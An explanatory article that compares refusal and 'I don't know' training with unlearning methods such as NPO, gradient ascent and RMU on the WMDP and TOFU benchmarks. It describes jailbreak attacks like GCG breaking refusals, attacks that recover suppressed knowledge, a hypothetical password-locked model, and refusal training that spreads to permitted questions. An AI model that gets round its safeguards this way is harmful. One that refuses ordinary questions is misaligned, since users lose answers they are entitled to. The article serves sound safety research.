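# Refusal and "I don't know" training as baselines for unlearning hazardous knowledge

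## What are unlearning and refusal training, and why compare them?

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict text from a large part of the public internet. Some of that text concerns the biology of dangerous pathogens or ways of breaking into computer systems, and the finished model can answer questions about it. A developer can change the model in two ways to keep this knowledge from users. Refusal training fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further, on a small set of examples) to decline questions on the topic. Machine unlearning is a family of methods meant to remove the knowledge itself. Researchers disagree about whether current methods do that or only produce a more elaborate kind of refusal. One way to find out is to run the same tests on a model trained to refuse and an unlearned one.

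### The case for unlearning

Developers could keep hazardous material out of the training data, but *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) considers it nearly impossible to remove every dangerous document from a corpus of trillions of tokens (word fragments). Anyone able to fine-tune a filtered model may also put the material back. Developers therefore mostly intervene after pretraining. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which established unlearning as a safety topic, described refusal training as the primary safeguard against misuse.

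A well-known weakness of refusal training is that users keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get a model to answer what it has learned to decline. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that sophisticated attackers succeed around half the time when they have ten attempts. That figure covers safeguards in general, not just refusal training. The update also reports that success rates for one type of attack, prompt injection, fell over 2025.

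Li and colleagues built their argument on this weakness. They reasoned that a jailbreak can only draw out knowledge a model already has, so if the developer removes the hazardous knowledge first, even a successful jailbreak gives an attacker nothing useful. They tested one biology question and one cybersecurity question that Yi-34B, an open model with 34 billion parameters, refused to answer. GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of text to append to the prompt, broke the refusals in fewer than 50 optimisation steps. They then ran the same attack on a copy of Yi-34B that they had unlearned with their own method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which scrambles the model's internal activations on hazardous text. After 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one graphics processor, the copy was still producing gibberish. The contrast shows what Li and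 colleagues expected unlearning to add, but they used only two questions, and Łucki and colleagues later got much further with a version of the attack adapted to unlearned models.

The promise they described was for a company that keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the model) on its own servers and can apply unlearning as the last step before anyone uses the model. For models with public weights, they claimed only that unlearning would stop people from misusing the model as released. It would not stop people from teaching the model the material again, and in their own experiment, fine-tuning on the cybersecurity texts restored the lost performance. This exception has become more important, since the *International AI Safety Report* places open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

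Unlearning also makes a model less helpful to virologists and security professionals, who have legitimate uses for much of what an attacker would want to know. Li and colleagues therefore proposed serving the unlearned model to ordinary users and the original model to people the provider has vetted.

### Suppression and removal

Suppose one cook knows a family recipe but has promised never to share it, and another once knew the recipe but has forgotten it. Neither will give it to you if you ask. But after a few drinks, or a reminder of the first two ingredients, the first cook can recite the whole recipe, while the second has to learn it again.

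Suppression leaves knowledge in a model's weights but stops the model from expressing it, while removal takes the knowledge out of the weights. Refusal training produces something like suppression. The argument for unlearning depends on removal, because only removal leaves no knowledge for a jailbreak to recover.

The literature does not use these words consistently. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses "suppression-based" for methods that lower the probability of text about the unwanted topic, and "refusal-based" for methods that train the model towards a stock reply. Both terms name techniques, whereas suppression in the cook example is an outcome that any of the techniques, including RMU, could in principle produce. Li and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, writing that because RMU changes only three of the model's layers,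 it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Łucki and colleagues made that doubt their research question, asking whether unlearning differs from refusal training at all from an attacker's point of view.

### What the benchmarks contain

Every unlearning experiment needs a forget set, the material the model should lose, and nearly all use a retain set, the material it should keep. The retain set is there because it is easy to remove hazardous knowledge by damaging the model so badly that it outputs noise and is no longer useful.

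The field's two dominant benchmarks fill these sets very differently. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Publishing truly dangerous questions would help people who want to cause harm, so Li and colleagues collected proxy questions on precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge, and removed any that their experts considered sensitive. They kept 122 sensitive biology questions as a private check. The model they tested scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the proxy is reasonable.

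The forget set for biology is a collection of research papers, including those from which the experts wrote the questions. For cybersecurity, it is a collection of passages from the code-hosting site GitHub. The questions themselves are not used in unlearning, so a fall in the score has to come from something more general than blocking particular answers. Li and colleagues unlearned only biology and cybersecurity. They kept the chemistry questions for measurement only, because they doubted that the safety gain from unlearning chemistry would justify the damage to general ability.

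Researchers usually check general ability with MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 four-option questions, 14,079 of them in the test set, across 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Random guessing scores 25%. A good unlearning method lowers WMDP accuracy towards 25% without changing MMLU accuracy. On Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, RMU lowered WMDP accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% in biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% in cybersecurity, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

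Accuracy fell more in some subjects close to the target than the average suggests. On MMLU's virology questions it dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing, and on computer security from 65.0% to 45.0%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the choice of retain set. They had prepared sets on general biology and general computing, but RMU worked better with ordinary Wikipedia text, which does little to distinguish harmless virology from hazardous virology.

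TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, tests unlearning on invented facts instead of real knowledge. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all, on matters such as birthplace, parents' professions and prizes. Because these authors don't appear in any model's pretraining data, the experimenter first fine-tunes a model on all 200 and then tries to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them (2, 10 or 20 authors). The remaining authors are the retain set. Two further sets of questions, on real authors and on general facts about the world, measure how much unlearning damages the model's other knowledge.

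An advantage of the artificial set-up is that the experimenter can fine-tune the same starting model on the retain set only, which produces a reference model with no knowledge of the forgotten authors. TOFU scores an unlearned model by how closely it resembles this reference model. WMDP has no equivalent. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) points out that models pick up the hazardous knowledge during web-scale pretraining, and that repeating the pretraining without it is not feasible.

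This makes TOFU less realistic. The model has only just learned the facts, from one small file, and *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that the preliminary fine-tuning already makes models markedly worse at following instructions, which makes it harder to measure the damage unlearning does afterwards. The forget sets of TOFU and WMDP also differ in scope. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes undoing the effect of particular training examples from removing everything the model knows about the subject they represent. In TOFU the two tasks coincide, because the forget set contains everything the model has read about the fictitious authors it covers. WMDP's papers are only a sample of what a model has read about virology, so the unlearning method has to generalise from them to the rest.

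### Why include a model that only refuses?

A baseline is a simpler alternative that is tested in the same way as the method under study. Comparing the two shows how much of a result is due to the method's distinctive feature. For unlearning, that feature is the removal of knowledge, so the informative baseline is a model that still has the knowledge but has been trained not to give it.

Li and colleagues did not include a refusal-training baseline. They compared RMU with three other unlearning methods (LLMU, SCRUB and SSD), which left Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy at between 43.8% and 59.5% and lowered its MMLU score more than RMU did. This is good evidence that RMU is better than those methods at lowering WMDP scores while preserving MMLU scores, but it doesn't show whether RMU lowers WMDP scores in a way that refusal training could not. Li and colleagues also wrote that a model with a low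 WMDP score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. This inference assumes that a model that still had the knowledge would score higher.

Łucki and colleagues tested the assumption. They fine-tuned Zephyr-7B to refuse questions on the WMDP topics, using DPO (Direct Preference Optimization, a standard safety-training method that makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one), and set it beside RMU and NPO, an unlearning method derived from DPO. They read off whichever option letter the model considered most probable, so a refusal in words could not by itself lower the score. These are the results, with no attempt yet to recover anything:

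| Zephyr-7B after | WMDP biology accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no intervention | 64.4% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.1% |
| refusal training (DPO) | 27.9% | 49.7% |

The model trained to refuse has the lowest biology score of the three. RMU keeps more general ability, which is useful to a developer but doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone. A test result supports one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. If a model that merely refuses can score 27.9%, then a score of 29.9% is about as likely when knowledge is suppressed as when it is removed, so it gives little reason to favour either explanation.

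The result does not show that RMU only suppresses knowledge, either. Two models can reach the same score for different reasons, and refusal training on these topics could conceivably remove some of the knowledge itself. Distinguishing these cases requires a recovery test, which is an intervention that should bring back suppressed knowledge without teaching it again, like the reminder of the first two ingredients. The test should also be run on the refusal-trained model, because RMU's recovery figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much the same intervention recovers from a model trained only to decline.

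The baseline is so often missing partly because it needs questions and answers, which not every benchmark supplies for training. *TOFU* included it from the start. Its forget set already consists of questions and answers, so Maini and colleagues only had to replace the answers with about a hundred wordings of "I do not know" (this is IDK training, a milder alternative to refusal training). WMDP supplies plain documents, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) leaves DPO and IDK training out of its WMDP experiments on the ground that they need dialogue-style data. This obstacle is not large, since Łucki and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions from the WMDP documents. A newer benchmark of text and images, *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026), gives each fact a correct answer, a false one and a standard refusal, so that refusal training, DPO, NPO and gradient ascent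 (training that makes the correct answer less probable) can be compared on the same facts.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for making a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. They class refusal training as alignment and say that WMDP measures the suppression of a capability. On this account, refusal and unlearning have separate goals and each needs its own baseline. Comparing them is still useful, because they also complain that a model can score low on the forget set merely by not disclosing what it knows, and a refusal baseline is the most direct way to measure how much non-disclosure alone lowers the score. The distinction perhaps doesn't matfor a model behind a well-guarded interface, so long as nobody gets the dangerous answer. It does matter when a jailbreak succeeds, and Li and colleagues gave safety in that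 case as their reason for preferring unlearning to refusal.

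## How does each method change the model?

Refusal training, gradient ascent, NPO and RMU are all forms of fine-tuning, and they differ mainly in the loss, a formula that scores the model on each training example (lower is better). Each training step makes a small change to the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The loss defines what a method rewards, but not how the weights achieve it. The losses below score either the probabilities of certain answers or the activations inside the network. None of them measures how much knowledge is left in the weights, so a model can reach a low loss by losing the knowledge or by merely suppressing it.

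Most of the formulas use only four probabilities. For example, one question in the TOFU forget set asks for the name of an author born in Kuwait City in 1956. The true answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an invented name.

- p is the probability that the model gives to the true answer to a forget-set question.
- q is the probability that it gives to a refusal, such as "I don't know", on the same question.
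- r is the probability that it gives to the right answer to a retain-set question.
- s is the probability that it gives to a refusal on that retain-set question.

The subscript 0 marks a value in the original model, before unlearning, so p₀ and q₀ stay fixed while p and q change. Papers on NPO call this original model, which was trained on the whole forget set, the "reference model". The name is confusing because TOFU uses it for a model that was never trained on the forget set.

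A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.12. Unlearning can therefore change p by a very large factor without changing any single token's probability much. Each formula below gives the loss for one example, and training averages it over the whole set.

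### IDK training

In the version that Maini and colleagues used on TOFU, the loss for IDK training is

loss = −log q − log r

The term −log q is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for teaching a model to produce a given text. It is 4.6 when the probability of the refusal is 1% and 0.01 when it is 99%, so minimizing the loss raises q. The term −log r is there to raise the probability of right answers on the retain set, to keep the model from forgetting them. For each forget-set question, the training procedure draws one retain-set question at random.

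Maini and colleagues call IDK training "Preference Optimization", although it doesn't use the DPO loss. They also tried that loss and found it unstable and hard to optimise. A row labelled "preference optimization" in a TOFU comparison may therefore show results for plain IDK training.

The formula does not include p, the probability of the true answer. p still falls, because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one. If q is 0.95, p cannot be above 0.05. But a model can make nearly all of this change at the first token, by starting with "I" instead of "The". IDK training never shows the model the opening words of the true answer, so it gives no direct signal about how to continue them. Nothing in the loss would make the model forget the author's name.

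### DPO with a refusal as the preferred answer

DPO was designed for pairs of answers that people have compared. For refusal training, the refusal is the preferred answer and the true answer is the rejected one. In the notation of Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, the loss is

loss = −(1/β) log σ( β log(q/q₀) − β log(p/p₀) )

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The ratio q/q₀ measures how much the refusal's probability has changed since training began, and p/p₀ measures the same for the true answer. The loss falls as q/q₀ grows relative to p/p₀. The larger the positive number β, the sooner the method stops widening the gap between the two ratios.

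The model can widen the gap by raising q or by lowering p, and the derivative of the loss contains both pushes with equal strength. That strength is

(p/p₀)ᵝ / ( (p/p₀)ᵝ + (q/q₀)ᵝ )

The strength of the DPO update starts at 0.5, when the ratios of p (the true answer's probability) and q (the refusal's probability) to their initial values are both 1, and shrinks as the gap between the ratios grows. Suppose β is 0.1 and the refusal starts with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, which is plausible for a model that has only seen these questions answered. If q rises to 0.5 while p only halves, from 0.8 to 0.4, the strength drops to about 0.01. The push against the true answer is then almost gone, although the answer is still quite probable. So the DPO loss rewards lowering p, but the model can satisfy it almost entirely by learning to refuse.

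### From DPO to NPO

Zhang and colleagues observed that a forget set supplies an answer to avoid but no answer to prefer. They therefore deleted the part of the DPO loss that contains q, which leaves the NPO loss:

loss = −(2/β) log σ( −β log(p/p₀) ) = (2/β) log( 1 + (p/p₀)ᵝ )

The two expressions are equal by the definition of σ. A leading factor of 2 instead of 1 only rescales the loss. NPO only rewards the model for giving the true answer a lower probability than the original model did. Researchers usually add the retain term −log r, as in IDK training.

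NPO doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) call such methods untargeted in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, and call IDK training and DPO targeted because they prescribe a reply. When NPO lowers the probability of the true answer, the probability of another answer of the same kind often rises. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained with NPO to forget two authors answered the Kuwait City question with a fluent, confident sentence naming Fatima Al-Sabah.

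The retain term seems to contribute to this fluency. When Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2 on TOFU, the model kept more of its general ability and, to their surprise, also became more like the reference model on the forget set. With a weight of 5, forgetting got worse again. They conjecture that the retain term preserves the usual sentence patterns while NPO removes the particular names.

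DPO and NPO thus share the term that pushes the true answer down, which IDK training lacks. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless found that DPO left the true answer much more probable than NPO did. After training to forget ten TOFU authors, the tokens of the true answer had an average probability of 0.09 under NPO, 0.49 under DPO and 0.60 under IDK training, each with the ordinary retain term. With two authors to forget, the probability was 0.84 under DPO, higher than the 0.72 under IDK training. The shared term had little effect in those runs, as would happen if training had mostly made the refusal more likely.

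Still, a model trained to refuse with DPO is not quite an ideal control, because the control should only withhold the true answer. The DPO loss also rewards making that answer less probable, which could matter more with other data or more training than it did on TOFU. IDK training is a better control in this respect.

### From NPO to gradient ascent

If β is made smaller and smaller, NPO turns into gradient ascent. The derivation takes three steps.

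1. For a very small β, (p/p₀)ᵝ is approximately 1 + β log(p/p₀). The NPO loss is then about (2/β) log( 2 + β log(p/p₀) ).
2. The logarithm of 2 plus a small number is about log 2 plus half that number. The loss becomes (2/β) ( log 2 + (β/2) log(p/p₀) ).
3. Multiplying out gives (2/β) log 2 + log p − log p₀.

Training can change only log p, because the other two terms do not depend on the current weights. What remains is the loss for gradient ascent:

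loss = log p

Ordinary training minimises −log p, so gradient ascent is ordinary training with the sign reversed. The hope behind it is that reversing the updates on the forget set will approximately undo what the model learned from it. Maini and colleagues also tested GradDiff, which adds the retain term:

loss = log p − log r

GradDiff rewards wrong answers on the forget set and right answers on the retain set. Some papers replace the retain-set term, −log r, with one that keeps all of the model's next-token probabilities on the retain set close to the original model's. This term penalises any change in those probabilities, even one that leaves the right answer as probable as before.

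### Why gradient ascent wrecks the model sooner than NPO

Ordinary training slows down as the model learns. In a simple classifier, the size of each update is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the right answer, so the updates shrink towards zero as p approaches 1. Gradient ascent lowers p instead, so 1 − p approaches 1 and the updates stay near full size even after the answer has become extremely improbable. The loss it minimises, log p, also has no lowest value, since halving p lowers it by 0.69 whether p is 0.5 or 10⁻³⁰.

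These updates also change weights that the model uses for everything else. The model loses all its general ability and outputs gibberish, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. When they used gradient ascent to make a model forget two TOFU authors, the model came closest to the reference model at the sixth update and then quickly got worse. An engineer could stop training at the best update, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that would predict which one it is.

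The NPO loss cannot go below zero, and its updates shrink as it approaches that floor. Zhang and colleagues show that an NPO update is a gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight,

W = 2pᵝ / ( pᵝ + p₀ᵝ )

which depends only on β and on the ratio of p to p₀. These are its values for four ratios. The middle column uses β = 0.1, the setting that Yuan and colleagues chose for NPO, and the third shows how a smaller β brings NPO closer to gradient ascent.

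| p divided by p₀ | W with β = 0.1 | W with β = 0.01 | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start of training) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.18 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.02 | 0.77 | 1 |

For an answer of twenty tokens, a ratio of 10⁻¹⁰ means that each token has on average about a third of its original probability. At 10⁻²⁰, each token has on average a tenth, and NPO with β = 0.1 gives the example only 2% of the weight it has in gradient ascent, so the example has little further effect on the model.

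Zhang and colleagues also proved that the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of updates under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Their proof covers logistic regression, a far simpler model than a neural network, and assumes that the forget examples have little in common with each other. The result supports the explanation but doesn't guarantee anything about language models. They saw the same difference in a small synthetic experiment with a retain term. On the retain data, the model trained with gradient ascent kept moving away from a retrained model, while the gap levelled off under NPO and DPO.

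An experiment by Yuan and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the comparison with p₀ restrains NPO. They asked a model to forget TOFU authors in a series of small requests, and at each request they used the latest unlearned model as the new "original". This reset both the ratio and W to 1. The model's general ability fell to almost zero within a few requests, but it stayed stable when they used the very first model for comparison throughout.

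The restraint has two weaknesses. First, W is close to 1 for every example at the beginning, so NPO starts out as plain gradient ascent. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces much of NPO's damage to general ability to these early updates. The paper's variant, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for answer length instead. Second, NPO slows down once the answer is improbable enough, whether or not the model has lost the underlying fact. Yuan and colleagues found that going from five to ten passes over the data brought little further forgetting.

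### Why refusals spread, and what IDK+AP does about it

Collapse is mainly a danger for methods that push down the probability of the true answer without limit. With IDK training, the problem is instead that the model starts refusing questions it should answer. In TOFU, retain questions have the same form as forget questions but name different authors. The easiest way for a model to refuse forget questions more often is to become more likely to refuse all questions of that form, including retain questions.

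The usual retain term does little to prevent this. It contains r but not s, so it rewards keeping the right answer probable but does not directly penalise the refusal. In one TOFU run by Yuan and colleagues, the tokens of the right answers to retained questions still had an average probability of 0.74, yet the model's actual replies shared almost no words with those answers. This is likely because the first token mostly determines whether the model answers or refuses, whereas the retain loss is spread over all the tokens. The model could therefore keep the rest of the right answer probable but no longer start it.

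Yuan and colleagues therefore replaced the retain term with one they call answer preservation (AP). Together with IDK training it gives

loss = −log q + (1/β) log( 1 + (s/r)ᵝ )

The new term shrinks as the refusal becomes less probable relative to the right answer on a retained question. It is DPO with the roles reversed, so that the right answer is preferred and the refusal rejected, but without the comparison to the original model. On the forget set, the model still learns to refuse, and the loss still does not contain p.

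The strength of the AP term also varies. It equals 1/(1 + (r/s)ᵝ), where r/s is the probability of the right answer divided by that of the refusal. With β = 0.1, the strength is 0.01 when r/s is 10²⁰, 0.09 when it is 10¹⁰, and 0.5 when it is 1. The term therefore has very little effect at first, and it counteracts refusals more strongly as they start to displace right answers.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method outside TOFU by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to forget 20 real people. They used another 20 people as the retain set and measured the damage on 20 more who appeared in neither set. For those last 20, a combined score for answer quality fell from 0.61 to 0.00 after IDK training with the ordinary retain term, but only to 0.53 after IDK+AP. Both methods scored about 0.82 on forgetting. The combined score is a harmonic mean, which is zero if any component is zero,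 so 0.00 doesn't mean that every aspect of the answers was ruined, but it fits their description of a model that treats the people it should remember almost like those it should forget.

The results on other benchmarks indicate how far the refusals travelled. These are the percentages of correct answers on TriviaQA, which asks short factual questions, and on GSM8K, which sets arithmetic problems in words:

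| Llama-3-8B-Instruct after | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| no intervention | 51.1% | 75.5% |
| IDK training with the ordinary retain term | 24.8% | 74.5% |
| IDK+AP | 33.6% | 73.2% |

Plain IDK training halved accuracy on the short factual questions in TriviaQA but hardly affected arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues suspect that TriviaQA accuracy fell because its questions closely resemble the forget set in form. IDK+AP recovered about a third of the lost accuracy, so it reduces the spread of refusals but doesn't confine them to questions about the 20 people.

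AP also depends on having a large enough retain set. In one test, the model had to forget TOFU in nine successive portions of 10%, so the retain set shrank each round. The model's general knowledge deteriorated in the last few rounds, even though its answers about the remaining authors did not. Adding examples from an unrelated set of instructions largely prevented this decline. A developer who wants a model to refuse only virology questions would therefore need retain questions from well beyond biology.

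### RMU

RMU's loss contains no answers at all, right or wrong. As a model reads a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, its activations, and passes them on to the next layer. Li and colleagues train the model on the activations at a single layer. Let a be the original model's activations for a token and a′ those of the model in training. The loss has two parts:

forget loss = ‖a′ − c·u‖², on documents from the forget set

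retain loss = ‖a′ − a‖², on ordinary text

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The double bars with the square stand for squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in two lists. The vector u is a list of random numbers, scaled to length 1, that Li and colleagues draw once and keep throughout training. The scale c sets how far from zero the target lies, and α sets how much the retain loss counts. With α = 1,200, a squared distance of 1 on ordinary text adds as much to the total loss as a squared distance of 1,200 on hazardous text.

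The forget loss trains the model to produce the same meaningless activations for every token of any hazardous document. If training succeeded completely, the later layers would receive no information about the text, so the model could not respond to it sensibly. The retain loss trains the model to process all other text as it did before.

Li and colleagues chose the layer and the other settings separately for each model by searching over possible values.

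| Model | Layer | c | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1,600 |

Training updates only the MLPs in the chosen layer and the two layers before it. Li and colleagues think the MLPs are where the model's knowledge is encoded. Updates alternate between the two topics, biology and cybersecurity.

An earlier version of the method, CUT, steered the activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues found that its effect came from making the activations larger, not from the direction it steered them in, so they replaced the novice direction with a random vector and lost no performance. They think later layers have trouble processing such large activations.

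Common words such as "the" occur in both virology papers and Wikipedia articles. RMU must move their activations to c·u in the papers and leave them unchanged in the articles, so the three layers have to use context to distinguish the two kinds of text. The objective therefore rewards detecting the topic and scrambling the activations when it appears. All the layers after the chosen one keep their original weights, along with any knowledge those weights hold. In this respect RMU's objective is closer to refusal training than the word "unlearning" suggests, since both train the model to treat one topic differently, whether by giving a polite reply or by producing noise.

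### The methods side by side

Gradient ascent and NPO can in principle lower the probability of any text, while IDK training and DPO need questions. TOFU applies gradient ascent to answers, but Li and colleagues ran LLMU, an older method that includes gradient ascent, on the plain WMDP documents. When one method uses documents and another uses questions, their results may differ because of the data rather than the loss.

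| Method | Trains on | Acts on | What the model then writes about the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDK training | questions paired with "I don't know" | outputs: raises the refusal | a refusal, often on retained questions too |
| IDK+AP | the same, plus retained questions with both the right answer and a refusal | outputs: raises the refusal on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set | a refusal, with fewer on retained questions |
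| DPO with a refusal | questions with a refusal and the true answer | outputs: raises the refusal and lowers the true answer | a refusal, often on retained questions too |
| NPO | question-answer pairs or documents | outputs: lowers the true answer, ever more gently | usually a fluent wrong answer, sometimes repeated text |
| Gradient ascent and GradDiff | question-answer pairs or documents | outputs: lowers the true answer without limit | repeated words or gibberish |
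| RMU | documents | activations at one layer | often gibberish |

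## What would count as a difference in kind?

An unlearning method differs in kind from refusal training if it meets a standard that refusal training cannot meet. Researchers use at least three such standards, often without saying which. Retraining equivalence means nobody could tell the model from one trained without the forget set. Absence of information means the weights no longer depend on the forgotten facts. Inaccessibility means nobody can recover the knowledge with the resources they have. A model can meet one standard and fail another, so the same method may be called unlearning in one paper and suppression in another.

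### Retraining equivalence

Yoon and colleagues give the definition from classical machine unlearning. Take a training set D, a forget set F inside it, and R, which is everything in D except F. Let Θ′ be the model after unlearning and Θ_R a model trained from scratch on R. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. The definition therefore compares the probability distributions of the two models, written L:

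exact unlearning: L(Θ′) = L(Θ_R)

approximate unlearning: Dist( L(Θ′), L(Θ_R) ) ≤ τ

Dist is a measure of the distance between two distributions, and τ is the largest distance one is willing to accept. The distance can concern the weights themselves or the models' replies to a set of prompts. A popular version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. It requires, for every set S of possible outcomes,

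Pr[Θ′ in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_R in S] + δ

and the same with the two models swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell the models apart.

Refusal training fails this test by design. Suppose an IDK-trained model replies "I don't know" to the TOFU question about the author from Kuwait City 95 times in 100. TOFU's reference model was fine-tuned only on questions with answers, so it will usually guess a name; suppose it declines once in 100. With δ at zero, e^ε must be at least 95, so ε must be at least 4.55, compared with 0 for two models with identical replies.

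A partly correct answer can be closer than a refusal to the behavior of the reference model, which has no knowledge of the author. Suppose the reference model guesses "Fatima Al-Kuwaiti" because the question mentions Kuwait. The guess contains one of the three words in the true answer, "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti". A refusal contains none, so it scores better on any metric that rewards low overlap with the true answer, even though the reference model didn't refuse. Yoon and colleagues criticize many evaluations for omitting the reference model and treating a lower score as better.

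They also apply the standard to skills. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's mathematical solutions without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. The company could train the model to refuse the problems those solutions cover, but the model would keep the general improvement. A model retrained without the solutions would lack that improvement, so the refusing model again fails the standard, this time on problems it doesn't refuse.

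For hazardous knowledge, however, a model can meet this standard and still be dangerous. If the same information appears elsewhere in R, the retrained model will know it, and Yoon and colleagues accept that a correctly unlearned model should then know it too. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) also stress that retraining a model without a particular paper on designing viruses does not guarantee anything about what the model will write, because models generalise from the rest of their data. Similarly, a model retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still be able to draw him.

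### No information in the weights

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal fact by fact. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact, nobody should be able to tell from the weights whether the model comes from our world or from one where the WHO was founded in 1949 and the training texts gave that date.

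Let Y be the right answer, θ the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the fact if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which is how much inspecting the weights reduces a person's uncertainty about Y. If the two years are equally likely beforehand, that uncertainty starts at one bit. The weights may still vary from one training run to the next, as long as the variation gives no information about the year.

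A model trained to refuse the question gives the same reply in both worlds. But its weights come from an original model that had learned 1948 in one world and 1949 in the other, and the refusal loss does nothing to remove that difference. If someone can undo the refusal, they can recover the year, so the mutual information is still one bit.

Gradient ascent can fail less visibly. It lowers the probability of the correct year, which is 1948 in our world and 1949 in the other. If the model now always picks the wrong year, it scores zero on the question, but anyone who knows to reverse its choice can still recover the answer. RMU leaves most of the weights unchanged, so it can meet the standard only if those weights carry no information about the year.

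Nobody can retrain a large model in an alternative world for each fact, so Deeb and Roger instead fine-tune the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and test whether this restores others that can't be inferred from them. A high score is strong evidence that the weights still hold the facts. If the model picks the right year in 90% of two-choice questions, its weights hold on average at least 0.53 bits about each answer, which is one bit minus the 0.47 bits of uncertainty that a 10% error rate allows. A low score is weaker evidence that the facts are gone, since a better attack might have recovered more. Deeb and Roger give the example of a model whose facts are hidden in different parts of the network, where training on some might not uncover the rest.

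The definition covers only facts that one cannot practically guess. A model that has lost the WHO's founding date can still rule out a million years ago if it knows roughly what the WHO is. Deeb and Roger also consider their test hard to apply to a general ability such as programming, which does not split into independent facts. Much of what a virologist knows does not split that way either.

### Inaccessibility

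Whether knowledge is inaccessible depends on the attacker as well as the model. A claim that nobody can restore the knowledge is incomplete unless it specifies the attacker's access, computing power, data and skill. A refusal may stop a curious user who tries one prompt but not someone who runs an automated search for jailbreaks.

As in any recovery test, teaching the model the material from scratch doesn't count, because no model could pass if it did. An attack can easily supply the answer instead of recovering it. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), describes attacks that adjust the numerical representation of a prompt until the model produces a chosen answer. Such attacks can make a model produce text it has never seen, so their success doesn't show that the model had the knowledge.

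Knowledge can be inaccessible in practice while still present. A commenter on Roger's blog post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, imagines a model that appears to have forgotten hazardous facts unless the prompt contains a password. If fine-tuning could not break this lock, even someone with the weights might fail to extract the facts, but only until somebody found the password. No one has built such a lock, and the commenter notes that attackers can break all existing defences against fine-tuning.

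These four cases, two of them deliberately extreme, show how far the standards diverge:

| Model | Retraining equivalence | No information in the weights | Inaccessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without one virology paper whose contents appear elsewhere | yes | no | no |
| All weights set to zero | no | yes | yes |
| Hazardous facts behind an unbreakable password | no | no | yes, unless the password leaks |
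| Trained to refuse | no | no | only against weak attackers |

A model with its weights set to zero is useless, but it meets the criteria of absence of information and inaccessibility because neither requires the model to keep its other abilities. Researchers have to test these abilities separately. Retraining equivalence covers them, because the retrained model still has everything it learned from R.

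### Which standard deserves the name?

Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for retraining equivalence, and they sort the usual methods under other headings. Ren and colleagues sort the same methods by what their designers intended, and arrive at a different grouping:

| Method | Yoon and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent and NPO | suppression of output likelihood | intended to remove |
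| RMU | obfuscation of internal representations | intended to suppress |
| IDK training | behavioural refusal | intended to suppress |

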